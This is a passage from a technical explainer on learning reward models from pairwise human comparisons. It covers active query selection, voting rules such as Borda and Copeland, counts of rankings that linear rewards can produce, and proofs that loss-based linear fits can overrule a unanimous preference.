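where v is a reference point, such as the most common feature vector in the data, f sets the width of the confidence region, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse defined. Suppose that reply P has an estimated lead of 0.10 over the reference with a standard error of 0.02, and reply Q has an estimated lead of 0.25, mostly from the rare tenth feature, with a standard error of 0.2. The ordinary fit picks Q. Subtracting two standard errors leaves 0.06 for P and −0.15 for Q, so the pessimistic rule picks P.

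With this pessimistic rule, the loss depends on how well the data cover the best candidate. Poor coverage of other candidates does no harm, because the penalty keeps the rule from choosing them by mistake. But if the best candidate is unlike those in the data, the rule may pass over it, and only new comparisons can establish its value.

The formula doesn't carry over directly to a neural network that learns its own features. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the InstructGPT penalty for straying from the starting model serves the same purpose, by keeping replies close to those the data cover. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much straying a given amount of data can support. In their theoretical model the true rewards of replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. A policy trained on M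 comparisons, and allowed a divergence of K from its starting point, can then raise the average reward by at most

s √( 2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

where p is the share of replies that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1 and K is not the limiting factor, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises this ceiling by only 10%. The model is a harsh one, because independent rewards rule out learning anything about a reply that nobody compared. Real reward models do generalize through shared features, yet the same pattern appeared when Aouad and colleagues trained small language models as reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and the trend persisted when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels. A larger reward model supplied all the labels, so the experiment did not test disagreement between people.

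### Letting the learner choose the questions

A learner who can choose the pairs does not have to wait for informative ones. For error-free answers, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik give an algorithm that recovers the weights by binary search:

1. Start with the set of all nonnegative weight vectors that sum to 1. In the example this region has nine dimensions, because nine weights determine the tenth.
2. Choose an axis of the region and find the plane that cuts the region's width along that axis in half.
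3. Construct two candidates whose rewards are equal for all weights on that plane. The person's answer then shows on which side the true weights lie, and the algorithm discards the other side.
4. Repeat until the width is at most 2ε/√(d − 1), then move to the next axis. After the last axis, return the center of the remaining box.

In the example, the width along each axis starts at no more than 1.41 and must shrink to 0.033, which takes six halvings. The nine axes therefore take 54 questions in total, and this count involves no unknown constant. The true weights are then guaranteed to be within 0.05 of the center, regardless of where new candidates come from.

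Step 3 can be difficult. An engineer can design two robot trajectories with almost any features, and a survey can describe hypothetical recipients of a food donation, but writing a chatbot reply with a prescribed embedding is much harder, as Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik acknowledge.

Market researchers have long used a similar approach, the polyhedral method, to learn what customers value in a product. Each question cuts the set of possible weights roughly in half, but successive cuts can be almost parallel, leaving a long, thin region. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, prevent this by making d − 1 perpendicular cuts in each round. They prove that the region shrinks to a point, but the guaranteed rate is slow. In the ten-feature example, each round of nine questions cuts the radius of the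 smallest ball enclosing the region by at least 6%, which gives an upper limit of 558 questions. The method may need far fewer in practice, and in their experiments it converged about as well as the standard polyhedral method.

### Ranking a given list

Often the candidates already exist and the learner can choose only which of them to compare. A hundred candidates form 4,950 pairs. Without features, even the best sorting method needs about 525 comparisons, because there are 100! possible orders and each comparison can at most halve the number that remain. Features rule out most of these orders. Jamieson and Nowak count the possible rankings of m candidates when people rank them by distance from an ideal point in a d-dimensional feature space, a model that includes linear rewards. The count grows as m^(2d) instead of m!, so the minimum number of comparisons grows as 2d log₂ m. For m = 100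 and d = 10, a more exact count than m^(2d) gives a minimum of about 100 comparisons.

Their algorithm comes close to this minimum on average by asking only the questions that earlier answers leave open. Once it has ranked k candidates, the possible ideal points lie in a small region. If a new candidate is then compared with any one of the k, the chance that earlier answers don't already settle the result is at most 2da/k², where a is an unknown constant. The new candidate has k such comparisons, so it requires at most 2da/k questions on average. Adding these up over all m candidates gives about 2da ln m. In simulations with 100 candidates, the algorithm never used more than twice the theoretical minimum. By the 2da/k formula, a 101st candidate would require at most 0.2a further questions on average, so the earlier answers would settle nearly all of its comparisons.

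Random pairs are a very inefficient way to deduce the full ranking. With ten features, a learner who sees a random 93% of the 4,950 pairs has at most about an even chance of deducing it. The earlier estimate of 260 comparisons times a constant is consistent with this because it allows 5% of predictions to be wrong. Getting the last few percent right takes many more comparisons because those predictions involve near-ties, which few other comparisons help to settle.

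### Choosing questions when answers are noisy

One wrong answer can make a binary search discard the true weights, so the noisy version by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik repeats each question many times and follows the majority. If neither side has a clear majority, the true weights must lie close to the plane, and the algorithm stops searching along that axis. With logistic noise, the constants in their proof imply about 1.6 million repetitions of each question in the ten-feature example, or 87 million answers in total. The paper claims that this approach needs fewer comparisons than the bound for random pairs, but the claim depends on an algebra error. The number of repetitions grows as d/ε², not √d/ε.

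Majority voting wastes information because it ignores the size of the majority, which a logistic fit uses. In the equal-weights case, the large-sample formula shows that a logistic fit needs about 13,000 comparisons to reach a typical distance of 0.05 from the true weights, if each pair compares a candidate with five features at 1 and five at 0 with its opposite. Random pairs require about 85,000. Choosing the pairs well therefore reduces the number of comparisons six- or sevenfold, which is useful but far less than the reduction possible with error-free answers.

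Repetition also fails if people make the same mistake each time. Jamieson and Nowak handle this by inferring a doubtful comparison from several others that involve a third candidate. They tested the method on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals are. With two features per signal, it used 14.5% of the comparisons and got 31% of the pairs wrong. With three, it used 18.5% and got 29% wrong. A model fitted to all the judgments still got 23% wrong with two features and 21% with three, so most of the error came from the features or from inconsistent answers.

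Recent methods differ mostly in what each answer is meant to reveal. Two standard criteria from experimental design select comparisons that reduce either the volume of the confidence region for the weights (D-optimality) or the largest uncertainty about any pair (G-optimality). Liu, Shi and Sun point out that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. Zhao and Jun (2026) object in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that uncertainty about a pair matters only if it leaves the winner in doubt. If the plausible reward differences for one pair run from 0.2 to 1.8, the winner is already clear. A range from −0.1 to 0.2 is much narrower but leaves the winner uncertain, so their method would ask about that pair. On real and synthetic preference data, their method needed fewer labels than existing ones.

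Asking for comparisons until every pair has a clear winner is the right approach if every pair must be ordered correctly. But when two replies differ in reward by 0.05, finding the better one with 95% confidence takes about 4,300 answers if people compare only that pair, and a developer who just wants a good reply gains almost nothing from knowing which is better. Zhao and Jun assume that there are no exact ties, which no number of answers could settle.

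Other researchers choose comparisons to inform a particular decision. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) asks clinicians to compare patient outcomes, and picks the question expected to reveal the most about the share of patients for whom treatment is preferred. That share determines the best treatment policy, so the method doesn't need to learn weights that don't affect the share. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead picks questions to learn as much as possible about a robot's reward weights, and directs the person's attention to particular features in each question. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) selects comparisons for language models to judge, and combines their biased labels with a trusted sample.

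## How does this differ from an election that lists every candidate?

In a classical election, each voter typically ranks a fixed list of candidates, and any order of that list is a possible outcome.

Suppose three people rank four replies to a factual question. The reply called Plain has no examples or cited sources, Examples has three examples, Sources has three cited sources, and Mixed has one of each.

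| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Mixed | Examples | Sources |
| 2 | Examples | Mixed | Sources | Plain |
| 3 | Sources | Mixed | Plain | Examples |

Two of the three voters prefer Plain to Examples, two prefer Examples to Sources, and two prefer Sources to Plain. This circle of majorities is called a Condorcet cycle. Mixed beats each of the other replies by two votes to one, so it is outside the cycle and is the Condorcet winner.

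The Copeland rule ranks candidates by the number of rivals they beat in majority votes, so Mixed scores 3 and the others score 1 each. With four candidates, the Borda rule gives 3, 2 and 1 points for the first three places, so a candidate gets one point each time a voter prefers it to a rival. Mixed gets 6 points and the others get 4 each. Both rules therefore put Mixed first, although no voter ranks it first.

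Borda and Copeland can pick different winners because Borda counts the size of each majority and Copeland doesn't. In a 21-voter example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, candidate C beats B by 11 votes to 10 and also beats the other two candidates, A and D, so Copeland picks C. Borda picks B, by 44 points to 38, largely because all 21 voters prefer B to D while only 14 prefer C to D.

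### When most candidates are missing from the votes

None of these rules can place a fifth reply that nobody has ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that theorists usually define an aggregation rule for a fixed set of people and a fixed decision problem, which makes it harder to work out how the rule extends to other cases. A reward model's main purpose is to extend to other cases. Halpern and colleagues point out that the model has to generalize to new replies, new prompts and new people. An election among a sample of voters only has to generalize to new people.

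A reward model generalizes by using the candidates' features, which conflicts with two classical principles. One is neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all candidates alike. The features of Mixed, (1, 1), are the average of the other three feature vectors, (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3), so any linear reward gives Mixed the average of the other three rewards. Mixed can therefore never rank first, however people vote, although Plain can.

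The other is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists among the economist Kenneth Arrow's conditions on voting rules. It requires the group's order of two candidates to depend only on how individuals rank those two. A reward model violates this condition when it ranks two new replies that nobody has compared, because it has to use votes on other replies. Borda also violates it, even with a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model that satisfied it could learn nothing about new pairs.

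### How few rankings are feasible

Suppose three replies contain zero, one and two examples, and the number of examples is the only feature. The sign of its weight determines whether more examples are always better or always worse. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that only two of the six rankings are then feasible.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out the general count, which he described as the number of ways an art judge can rank n paintings by weighted averages of d attributes. He assumed that the feature vectors are in general position, meaning that no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on up to dimension d − 1. The number of feasible rankings, Q(n, d), then satisfies

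Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1), with Q(n, 1) = 2 and Q(2, d) = 2

for n of at least 2. To see why, picture every possible parameter vector θ as a point in d-dimensional space. The weights that give two candidates equal rewards form a hyperplane, and the hyperplanes for all the pairs divide the space into regions, one for each feasible ranking. A new candidate adds n hyperplanes, one for its tie with each earlier candidate. Each of them cuts Q(n, d − 1) of the old regions in two. No two of the new hyperplanes cross inside an old region, because if the new candidate ties with two earlier ones, those two also tie with each other, and an old boundary already runs there.

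With two features, the formula reduces to n(n − 1), so 6 rankings are feasible for three candidates and 12 for four. For ten candidates, 90 of the 3,628,800 possible rankings are feasible.

| Number of features | Feasible rankings of ten candidates | Share of all rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00006% |
| 2 | 90 | 0.0025% |
| 3 | 1,742 | 0.05% |
| 5 | 128,288 | 3.5% |
| 7 | 1,575,648 | 43% |
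| 8 | 2,903,040 | 80% |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 100% |

Every ranking is feasible if there are at most d + 1 candidates in general position. The difference vectors between one candidate and each of the others are then linearly independent, so for any set of reward differences, some θ produces it. With more candidates, some rankings are always infeasible. Nasipuri and colleagues overstate this when they write that most rankings are infeasible for any larger set, since 80% are still feasible with ten candidates and eight features.

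For long lists, however, most rankings are feasible only if the number of features is close to the number of candidates. Cover showed that with n candidates and d features, a random ranking is feasible with the same probability as getting at most d − 1 tails in n − 2 coin flips, where the coins land heads with probabilities 1/3, 1/4 and so on down to 1/n. Nearly all the coins land tails. With 1,000 candidates, it takes around 993 features for a random ranking to have about an even chance of being feasible.

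The candidates' positions determine which rankings are feasible. If four candidates form the corners of a quadrilateral, any of them can rank first. If one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, as Mixed does, it can never rank first or last. In both cases, 12 of the 24 rankings are feasible.

A language model's embedding usually has far more dimensions than there are replies to any one prompt, so every ranking of those replies is normally feasible. But the same θ is used for every prompt, which limits the combinations of rankings it can match. Four replies to one prompt give three independent difference vectors, so a linear head on a 768-dimensional embedding can match any combination of rankings for at most 256 such prompts. With 12,288 dimensions, the limit is 4,096. The InstructGPT training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

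### With free scores, Bradley-Terry ranks by Borda count

Now suppose that the model ignores features and gives each candidate its own free score, as the classical Bradley-Terry model does. If N voters each compare every pair, the number of comparisons that candidate a wins, w(a), is its Borda count. At the best fit, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

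w(a) = N Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)), summed over all c other than a

The right side is the number of wins the model predicts for a. If r(a) is greater than r(b), the model predicts more wins for a than for b, because a has a better chance than b against each remaining candidate and a better than even chance against b. Actual wins equal predicted wins, so a also has the higher Borda count. By the same argument, equal scores mean equal Borda counts, so the fitted scores rank the candidates exactly as Borda does. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo.

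In the four-reply election, the best free scores are ln 2 for Mixed and 0 for the others. The model then gives Mixed a 2/3 chance of winning each of its nine comparisons, so it predicts 6 wins, which equals Mixed's Borda count.

This result shows what kind of compromise the fit makes. Mixed wins because everyone ranks it second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favoring broadly acceptable replies over those that divide people, and note the classic criticism that this gives an advantage to bland ones. A developer can change the rule without noticing. Many developers replace the individual answers on each pair with a single majority label before fitting, so w(a) becomes the number of majorities that a wins, and the free scores rank by Copeland instead. (If one candidate wins every majority, this requires a penalty on squared scores to keep its score finite.)

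Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, studied the free-score model for a broad class of noise distributions, allowing for people to compare some pairs more often than others. They proved a version of Pareto optimality. If a beats b more often than b beats a, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other candidate, then a's fitted score is at least as high as b's. If it were lower, swapping the two scores would increase the likelihood.

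Bradley-Terry rankings can violate pairwise majority consistency. In their example, a beats b by 3 to 2, a beats c by 3 to 2, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the Bradley-Terry scores are 0 for a, about 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c, so b ranks first. As in Xing's example, b's large win over c outweighs its narrow loss to a.

This result doesn't require unequal numbers of comparisons, although Ge and colleagues say it depends strongly on them. The example uses 5, 5 and 11 comparisons, but Borda would still put b first if people compared every pair equally often and the percentages stayed the same. In an example from *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank all the candidates, so every pair is compared equally often. The majority ranking is C, B, D, A, yet Borda puts B first. Noothigattu and colleagues drew the three majority shares at random between 50% and 100% and found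 that Bradley-Terry violated the axiom in 16.6% of cases. With equal numbers of comparisons, the Borda result implies a rate of exactly one in six.

Unequal numbers of comparisons matter more for another axiom, separability, which requires that if two datasets both rank a above c, the combined dataset does too. In their counterexample, a beats c by 6 to 4 in both datasets. The first also has c beating b by 100 to 1, and the second has b beating a by 100 to 1. In the combined dataset, these lopsided results lead Bradley-Terry to rank c above b and b above a, despite a's 12 to 8 win over c. Bradley-Terry cannot violate separability if every pair in each dataset has the same number of comparisons, because the Borda points from the two datasets add up.

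### Why linear scores break the link to Borda

With free scores, the best fit has to match the number of wins of every candidate. A linear reward has only d weights to adjust, so it has to satisfy only d equations, one for each feature:

Σ x_a (w(a) − ŵ(a)) = 0, summed over all candidates a

Here x_a is the feature vector of a, and ŵ(a) is the number of wins the model predicts for a. The fit therefore matches the total of each feature over the winners of the comparisons, but the number of wins it predicts for an individual candidate can be wrong.

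The four-reply election shows how much this can lose. The three voters make 18 comparisons. Examples contains three examples and wins 4 comparisons, while Mixed contains one and wins 6, so the winners contain 18 examples in total, counted once per win. If every comparison were a coin flip, each reply would win 4.5 times on average, and the expected total would also be 13.5 + 4.5 = 18. The same is true for sources. Zero weights on both features therefore satisfy the equations and give the best linear fit. The model then gives the same score to all four replies and to every new one, although Mixed is the clear winner under both Borda and Copeland.

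No method of fitting could rank Mixed first with these two features. More generally, Ge and colleagues note that linear rewards cannot implement the Borda rule. The proof of Pareto optimality also fails, because all the candidates' scores depend on the same weights, so you usually can't swap two candidates' scores without changing others.

More features can restore the Borda ranking of the listed candidates, but they may make predictions about new ones less reliable. Suppose the developer adds a third feature, the number of examples times the number of sources. It equals 1 for Mixed and 0 for the others, so the four replies are in general position in three dimensions and every ranking is feasible. The best fit gives the new feature a weight of ln 2 and the other two a weight of zero, which reproduces the free scores. But the new feature equals 9 for a reply with three examples and three sources,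 so the model predicts that this reply would beat Plain with odds of 512 to 1. Voter 1, who ranks Plain first, would presumably dislike it.

### What older voting theory already covers

Voting theorists have long described candidates by features. In spatial voting, the features are positions on political issues, and voters rank candidates by distance from their own position, as in Jamieson and Nowak's model. So a voter's position determines how that voter would rank a new candidate whose positions are known. As in the linear model, only some rankings are possible. *Permutations of point sets in $\mathbb{R}^d$* (Carbonero, Castellano and colleagues, 2021) cites a formula for the maximum number, which Good and Tideman proved in 1977. It allows at most 4 of the 6 rankings for three candidates on a line, and at most 916 rankings for ten candidates in the plane. When all 916 are possible, they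 include the 90 that the linear model allows, because a very distant voter ranks candidates by how far they lie in the voter's direction.

Cover showed that one extra feature turns rankings by distance into linear ones. For a voter at position p, the squared distance to a candidate x satisfies

−‖x − p‖² = 2⟨p, x⟩ − ‖x‖² − ‖p‖²

The last term is the same for every candidate, so a linear function of x and ‖x‖² determines the voter's ranking. A developer can therefore represent spatial voters with a linear reward by adding ‖x‖² as a feature.

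Spatial voting restricts how each voter can rank the candidates but usually doesn't restrict the group's ranking. Carbonero and colleagues consider two people who rank candidates jointly by average distance. Suppose four candidates are at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on one issue and all at 0 on a second, and the two people are at (2, 0) and (10, 1). Their joint ranking is 2, 3, 4, 1. No single voter could have this ranking, because anyone closer to 2 than to 3 is also closer to 1 than to 4. In linear social choice, the corresponding restriction applies to the group's ranking as well as to each voter's.

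Arrow's theorem is that, except in the simplest cases, no rule meets all of his conditions, one of which is that the rule must work for every possible combination of voters' rankings. Some theorists have responded by studying elections in which only certain rankings can occur. The economist Duncan Black considered candidates arranged along a line, where each voter has a favorite and likes the candidates on either side less the farther away they are. With an odd number of voters, such "single-peaked" preferences never produce a majority cycle, and the majority ranking is itself single-peaked.

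Restricting voters to linear rewards helps less. With one feature, there are only two possible rankings, one the reverse of the other, and the majority chooses between them. But cycles can occur with as few as two features. The three rankings in the four-reply election produce a cycle among Plain, Examples and Sources, even though all three come from linear rewards, for example with weights of (−2, −3), (3, 1) and (−1, 3) on examples and sources.

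Missing votes are also a familiar problem. The free-score Bradley-Terry model can be fitted without comparing every pair, and computer scientists have studied which candidates could still win, or are certain to win, when voters have given only partial rankings. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a kidney-exchange project in which online workers compared patient profiles and researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each profile. New patients could then receive priority according to their profiles, without being added to the list as new candidates.

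These methods reveal little about a candidate that differs from all the listed ones. A fifth, unranked reply added to the four-reply election could receive anywhere from 0 to 12 Borda points. But if it has one example and no sources, and the voters have linear rewards, their earlier rankings determine 11 of its 12 comparisons. Voter 1 must rank it second, Voter 3 must rank it fourth, and Voter 2 must rank it third or fourth. It therefore gets 5 or 6 points, and Mixed still wins with 8.

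This way of ranking the fifth reply requires a linear reward for each voter but doesn't require one for the group as a whole. By contrast, the single linear reward fitted to this profile gives all five replies the same score.

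## Why can the fitted model overrule a unanimous preference?

When every candidate has its own free score, a Bradley-Terry fit respects unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues proved that this can fail when the reward is linear. With the logistic loss, or almost any other convex loss, the best-fitting linear reward can rank candidate B above candidate A even when every voter prefers A.

### What the theorem covers

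A loss-based rule picks the θ with the smallest total penalty. For each voter who prefers a to b, the penalty is ℓ(r(b) − r(a)), where ℓ is the loss function and r(b) − r(a) is the model's lead for the rejected candidate. The logistic loss is ℓ(x) = ln(1 + exp(x)). The theorem applies to any nonnegative loss that meets two conditions:

- Some value of x gives a lower loss than x = 0.
- The loss is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex. (A function is convex if its slope never falls as x rises, and a steadily rising slope makes it strictly convex.)

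The logistic loss, the exponential loss and the hinge loss, max(0, 1 + x), all meet both conditions. Every linear rule that minimizes a loss that meets them fails both Pareto optimality (PO) and pairwise majority consistency (PMC).

The first condition excludes losses for which a tie is as good as any other prediction. With max(0, x), for example, θ = 0 gives a total loss of zero on every profile, so every ranking counts as optimal. The second condition excludes a loss that only counts disagreements. Ge and colleagues concentrate on convex losses because these are easier to minimize.

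The theorem assumes that each voter has a linear reward and that the learner has every voter's complete ranking, so neither infeasible rankings nor missing data can explain these failures. Any single voter's reward satisfies PO, so a linear reward that satisfies PO always exists. The fitted reward violates PO in these cases because it has a lower loss.

### Four candidates and three voters

Four candidates are enough to show the reversal for the logistic loss. Voters 1 and 2 have weights (1, 4), and Voter 3 has weights (−1, 0).

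| Candidate | Feature vector | Reward for Voters 1 and 2 | Reward for Voter 3 | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.868 |
| b | (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.531 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.0024 |

Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates a, b, c′, c, and Voter 3 ranks them c′, c, b, a. All three prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair.

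The best logistic fit to their 18 comparisons is θ ≈ (0.337, 0.195), which ranks c above c′. The model gives c′ a 49.94% chance of beating c, although c′ won all three comparisons between the two. This violates PO. It also violates PMC, because a majority ranks the candidates a, b, c′, c, and the model returns a, b, c, c′ even though the majority's ranking is feasible.

With Bradley-Terry fitting and two features, the model can reverse a unanimous preference only if there are at least four candidates. With three candidates that don't lie on a line, a linear reward fits the comparisons as well as giving each candidate its own score would. If the three do lie on a line, voters who agree on one pair agree on all of them.

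### Why the disputed comparisons decide the weights

The reward of c′ is 0.005(θ₂ − 2θ₁), so c′ beats c only if the second weight is more than twice the first. The comparisons between c′ and c are the only evidence that it should be. All the other choices Voters 1 and 2 made are equally consistent with weights of (1, 0).

Among a, b and c alone, the voters split two to one on each pair, so each pair's share of the loss is smallest when the majority's choice leads by ln 2, or about 0.69. These leads can't all be achieved, because if a leads b by 0.69 and b leads c by 0.69, then a leads c by 1.39 instead of 0.69. The best compromise spaces the three candidates evenly, 0.47 apart. Going from b to a adds one unit of the first feature, while going from c to b adds one unit of each feature. If both steps are worth 0.47, the second feature must be worth nothing, so the fit is θ ≈ (0.47, 0). Voters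 1 and 2 value the second feature four times as much as the first, but its fitted weight is zero entirely because of the spacing of three candidates whose order is in dispute.

Comparing c′ with a and b as well changes the fit to about (0.355, 0.164). Adding the three unanimous answers then moves it in the right direction, to (0.337, 0.195), but not nearly far enough. An answer's pull on θ equals its difference vector multiplied by the probability the model gives to the opposite answer. The difference vector between a and c is 200 times as long as the one between c′ and c, so an answer about c′ and c has very little pull.

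The best weights that make c′ and c tie are about (0.205, 0.410). Switching to them would raise the total penalty, because the penalty on the three unanimous answers would fall by 0.004 while the penalty on the 15 disputed ones would rise by 0.016. For c′ to overtake c, the unanimous answers would have to count a little over eight times as much as the others.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as a conflict between two demands, because each comparison favors weights that put the preferred candidate ahead and weights that widen its lead. If each candidate's score can be set freely, the fit can widen one lead without reversing an unrelated pair. With linear rewards, the same few weights set every lead, so widening large leads in one direction may mean losing a small lead in another.

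### A limited budget

The reversal in this example depends on disagreement among the voters. If all three had submitted the same ranking, the data would have been separable, and only weights that ordered every pair correctly could have brought the loss close to zero.

Disputed comparisons keep the weights from growing without limit, so the fit has a finite "budget", as Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy call it in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They isolate the budget's effect in an example with a single voter by requiring θ to have length 1.

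In one instance of the paper's example, the voter's weights are (0.5, 1) and the candidates are at (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1). The voter's rewards are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third candidate should rank above the second. But the best-fitting weight vector θ of length 1 is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives the third candidate a reward of −0.094 and ranks it last.

The voter's own weights, scaled to length 1, would rank all three pairs correctly, but their total loss is 1.68, compared with 1.34 for the fitted weights. The fitted weights put almost all of their length on the first feature because this widens the first candidate's lead over both of the others. The difference vector between the other two is only 0.14 long, so ranking them incorrectly raises the loss only slightly.

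Regularization can have the same effect, since a penalty of a suitable strength on large weights produces exactly this solution. A reward model fitted to one person's consistent answers can therefore contradict one of those answers.

### Extending the example to other losses

Ge and colleagues use six candidates in their general proof. Three of them are a, b and c, at the same positions as above, and the others are near-copies a′, b′ and c′. A share p of the voters prefers a to b to c, and the rest have the opposite order. The proof then has three steps:

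1. For any loss that meets the conditions, there is some p above one half for which every best fit to a, b and c has a first weight above some positive number and a second weight below some fixed limit.
2. If each copy has exactly the same features as its original, the six-candidate loss is four times the three-candidate loss plus a constant. The best weights are therefore the same.
3. Move each copy a small distance ε, with c′ going to (−ε, δε). If δ is small enough, the weights from step 1 put c′ below c. A small move changes the best weights only slightly, so this order survives when ε is small, although every voter prefers c′.

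The right value of p depends on the loss, so an example that works for one loss may not work for another. For instance, the model fitted with the hinge loss ranks c′ above c in the four-candidate example.

The published proof mistakenly gives (1, 1) as the majority's weights while requiring δ to be less than 1. These weights give c′ a negative reward, ε(δ − 1), so the majority would prefer c and there would be no unanimous preference to violate. Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the proof contains an incorrect θ and that correcting it establishes the theorem. Weights of (1, k) produce the intended ranking if k is greater than 1/δ and ε is small. In the four-candidate example, δ is 0.5, so k must be greater than 2, as it is in the weights (1, 4).

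Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, instead keeps the weights (1, 1) and sets δ to 2, which also makes the preference unanimous. Rawat simulated this version for the logistic loss, with 60% of voters in the majority and some noise in their answers. As the number of comparisons per pair increased from 5 to 2,000, violations of both axioms became more frequent, and at 2,000 they occurred in all 30 runs. More data made the reversal more certain because the error is in what the rule estimates, and with fewer comparisons sampling noise had sometimes hidden it.

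### Polynomials and neural networks

The shared linear weights cause the problem, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that a more flexible reward model isn't enough to prevent it if the amount of flexibility is fixed in advance. They keep the voters linear and let the fitted reward be a polynomial of degree at most d in two features, x and y. For every d, they construct a profile on which the fit violates both PO and PMC. Their proof covers losses that are strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. These include the logistic loss but not the hinge loss.

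Two of the three voters care only about x, and the third cares only about y. Candidate c₁ is at the origin and candidate c₀ is at (δ, δ), for a small positive δ, so all three voters prefer c₀. Among all the candidates except c₀, more x always comes with less y, so the voters disagree about every other pair. To choose the positions, Hollender and Kraiczy first treat c₀ as if it were also at the origin and find the scores that fit best when they don't have to come from a polynomial. They then place the other candidates so that the polynomial −x − y gives each of them its best score. With d + 1 candidates on each of d parallel lines, no other polynomial of degree d or less fits as well.

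When c₀ moves back to (δ, δ), the best polynomial barely changes, so it gives c₀ a score of roughly −2δ, below c₁'s score of zero. The fitted reward penalizes both features near the origin, although no voter dislikes either. This happens because y falls faster than x rises among the other candidates, so −x − y increases with x, as the majority wants.

Hollender and Kraiczy's second result covers neural networks with one hidden layer of d ReLU units, for any d of at least 2. Each unit outputs zero on one side of a line and rises at a constant slope on the other, so the network's reward is a surface of flat pieces that can bend only along those d lines. They construct such a surface from d parallel strips, each steeper than the one before, and place many candidates on each strip so that every candidate gets its best free score.

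Any other network that fits equally well must have three candidates from each strip on a single flat piece, and those three points determine its slope. Matching all d slopes uses up every unit, so none is left to bend the surface between the two candidates whose order everyone agrees on. The surface slopes the wrong way there, so placing the two a small distance apart produces a PO violation. The theorem requires a finite limit on the size of the network's parameters, and the proof sets that limit high enough to allow this surface.

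These examples need more candidates as the model becomes more flexible. The polynomial construction uses 8 candidates for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10, and the network construction uses 27 for width 2 and 1,683 for width 10. Conversely, for any fixed set of candidates with different features, a polynomial of high enough degree can match any scores, and the fit then respects unanimity as free scores do. Whether the fit can overrule a unanimous preference therefore depends on how flexible the model is relative to the data. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks on a frozen embedding and to transformers of fixed architecture.

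### How much the reversal matters

The failure of PMC is the less troubling half of the theorem. Bradley-Terry fitting can violate PMC even with free scores, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the axiom is always desirable. If the voters form two groups, PMC can require the output to switch from one group's ranking to the other's as soon as the second group passes 50%, while a developer might reasonably prefer a ranking between the two.

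A rule that overrules everyone is harder to defend. Halpern and colleagues argue that unanimity matters even if it is rare, because a rule that violates it ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. The theorem shows that violations are possible, but not how often they occur. Nasipuri and colleagues found that a linear Bradley-Terry fit reversed about 2% of the unanimous pairs in a set of real rankings.

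The reversed pair in the four-candidate example is also nearly tied. If c′ were about eight times as far from c in the same direction, its comparisons would influence the fit enough for the model to rank it above c. At shorter distances, the model never gives c′ less than about a 49.9% chance of beating c. Candidate a still ranks first, as the majority wants, so the reversal wouldn't affect a developer who only needed the best of these four candidates.

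An error that is negligible on the compared candidates can be large on a new one. Suppose a fifth candidate, e, has the feature vector (−2, 1), and nobody has compared it with anything. The difference between e and c is 200 times the difference between c′ and c, so with linear rewards, every voter who prefers c′ to c must also prefer e to c. Under their own weights, all three voters give e a lead of 2 over c. The fitted model gives e a reward of −0.48 and only a 38% chance of beating c. If the voters had compared e instead of c′, the fitted model would have ranked e above c.

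Fitting a separate score to each candidate would avoid the reversal among the four compared candidates, but it could not score e, which was not compared. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that the restriction that lets a reward model generalize also breaks the guarantee that it will rank candidates consistently with unanimous preferences.

Training a language model on the reward can magnify small errors too. In the standard formulation, which Halpern and colleagues describe, the ideal trained model multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β measures how strongly training favors high-reward replies. The gap of 0.0024 between c and c′ raises the odds of c relative to c′ by 27% if β is 100, and elevenfold if β is 1,000. For the gap between c and e, a β of 10 raises the odds 120-fold. But if a were also a possible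 reply, strong optimization would favor it over all three, so the magnified error matters mainly for prompts without such a clear favorite.

How much PO matters also depends on who the voters are. If verdicts were independent coin flips, ten people would agree on only one pair in 512, so the axiom would rarely apply, but three voters would agree on one pair in four. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore consider PO most relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A violation then means that one reply is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another but receives a lower reward, and training on that reward pushes the language model toward the worse reply.

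## What other rules have been proposed, and what do they guarantee?

### Fitting to majority verdicts

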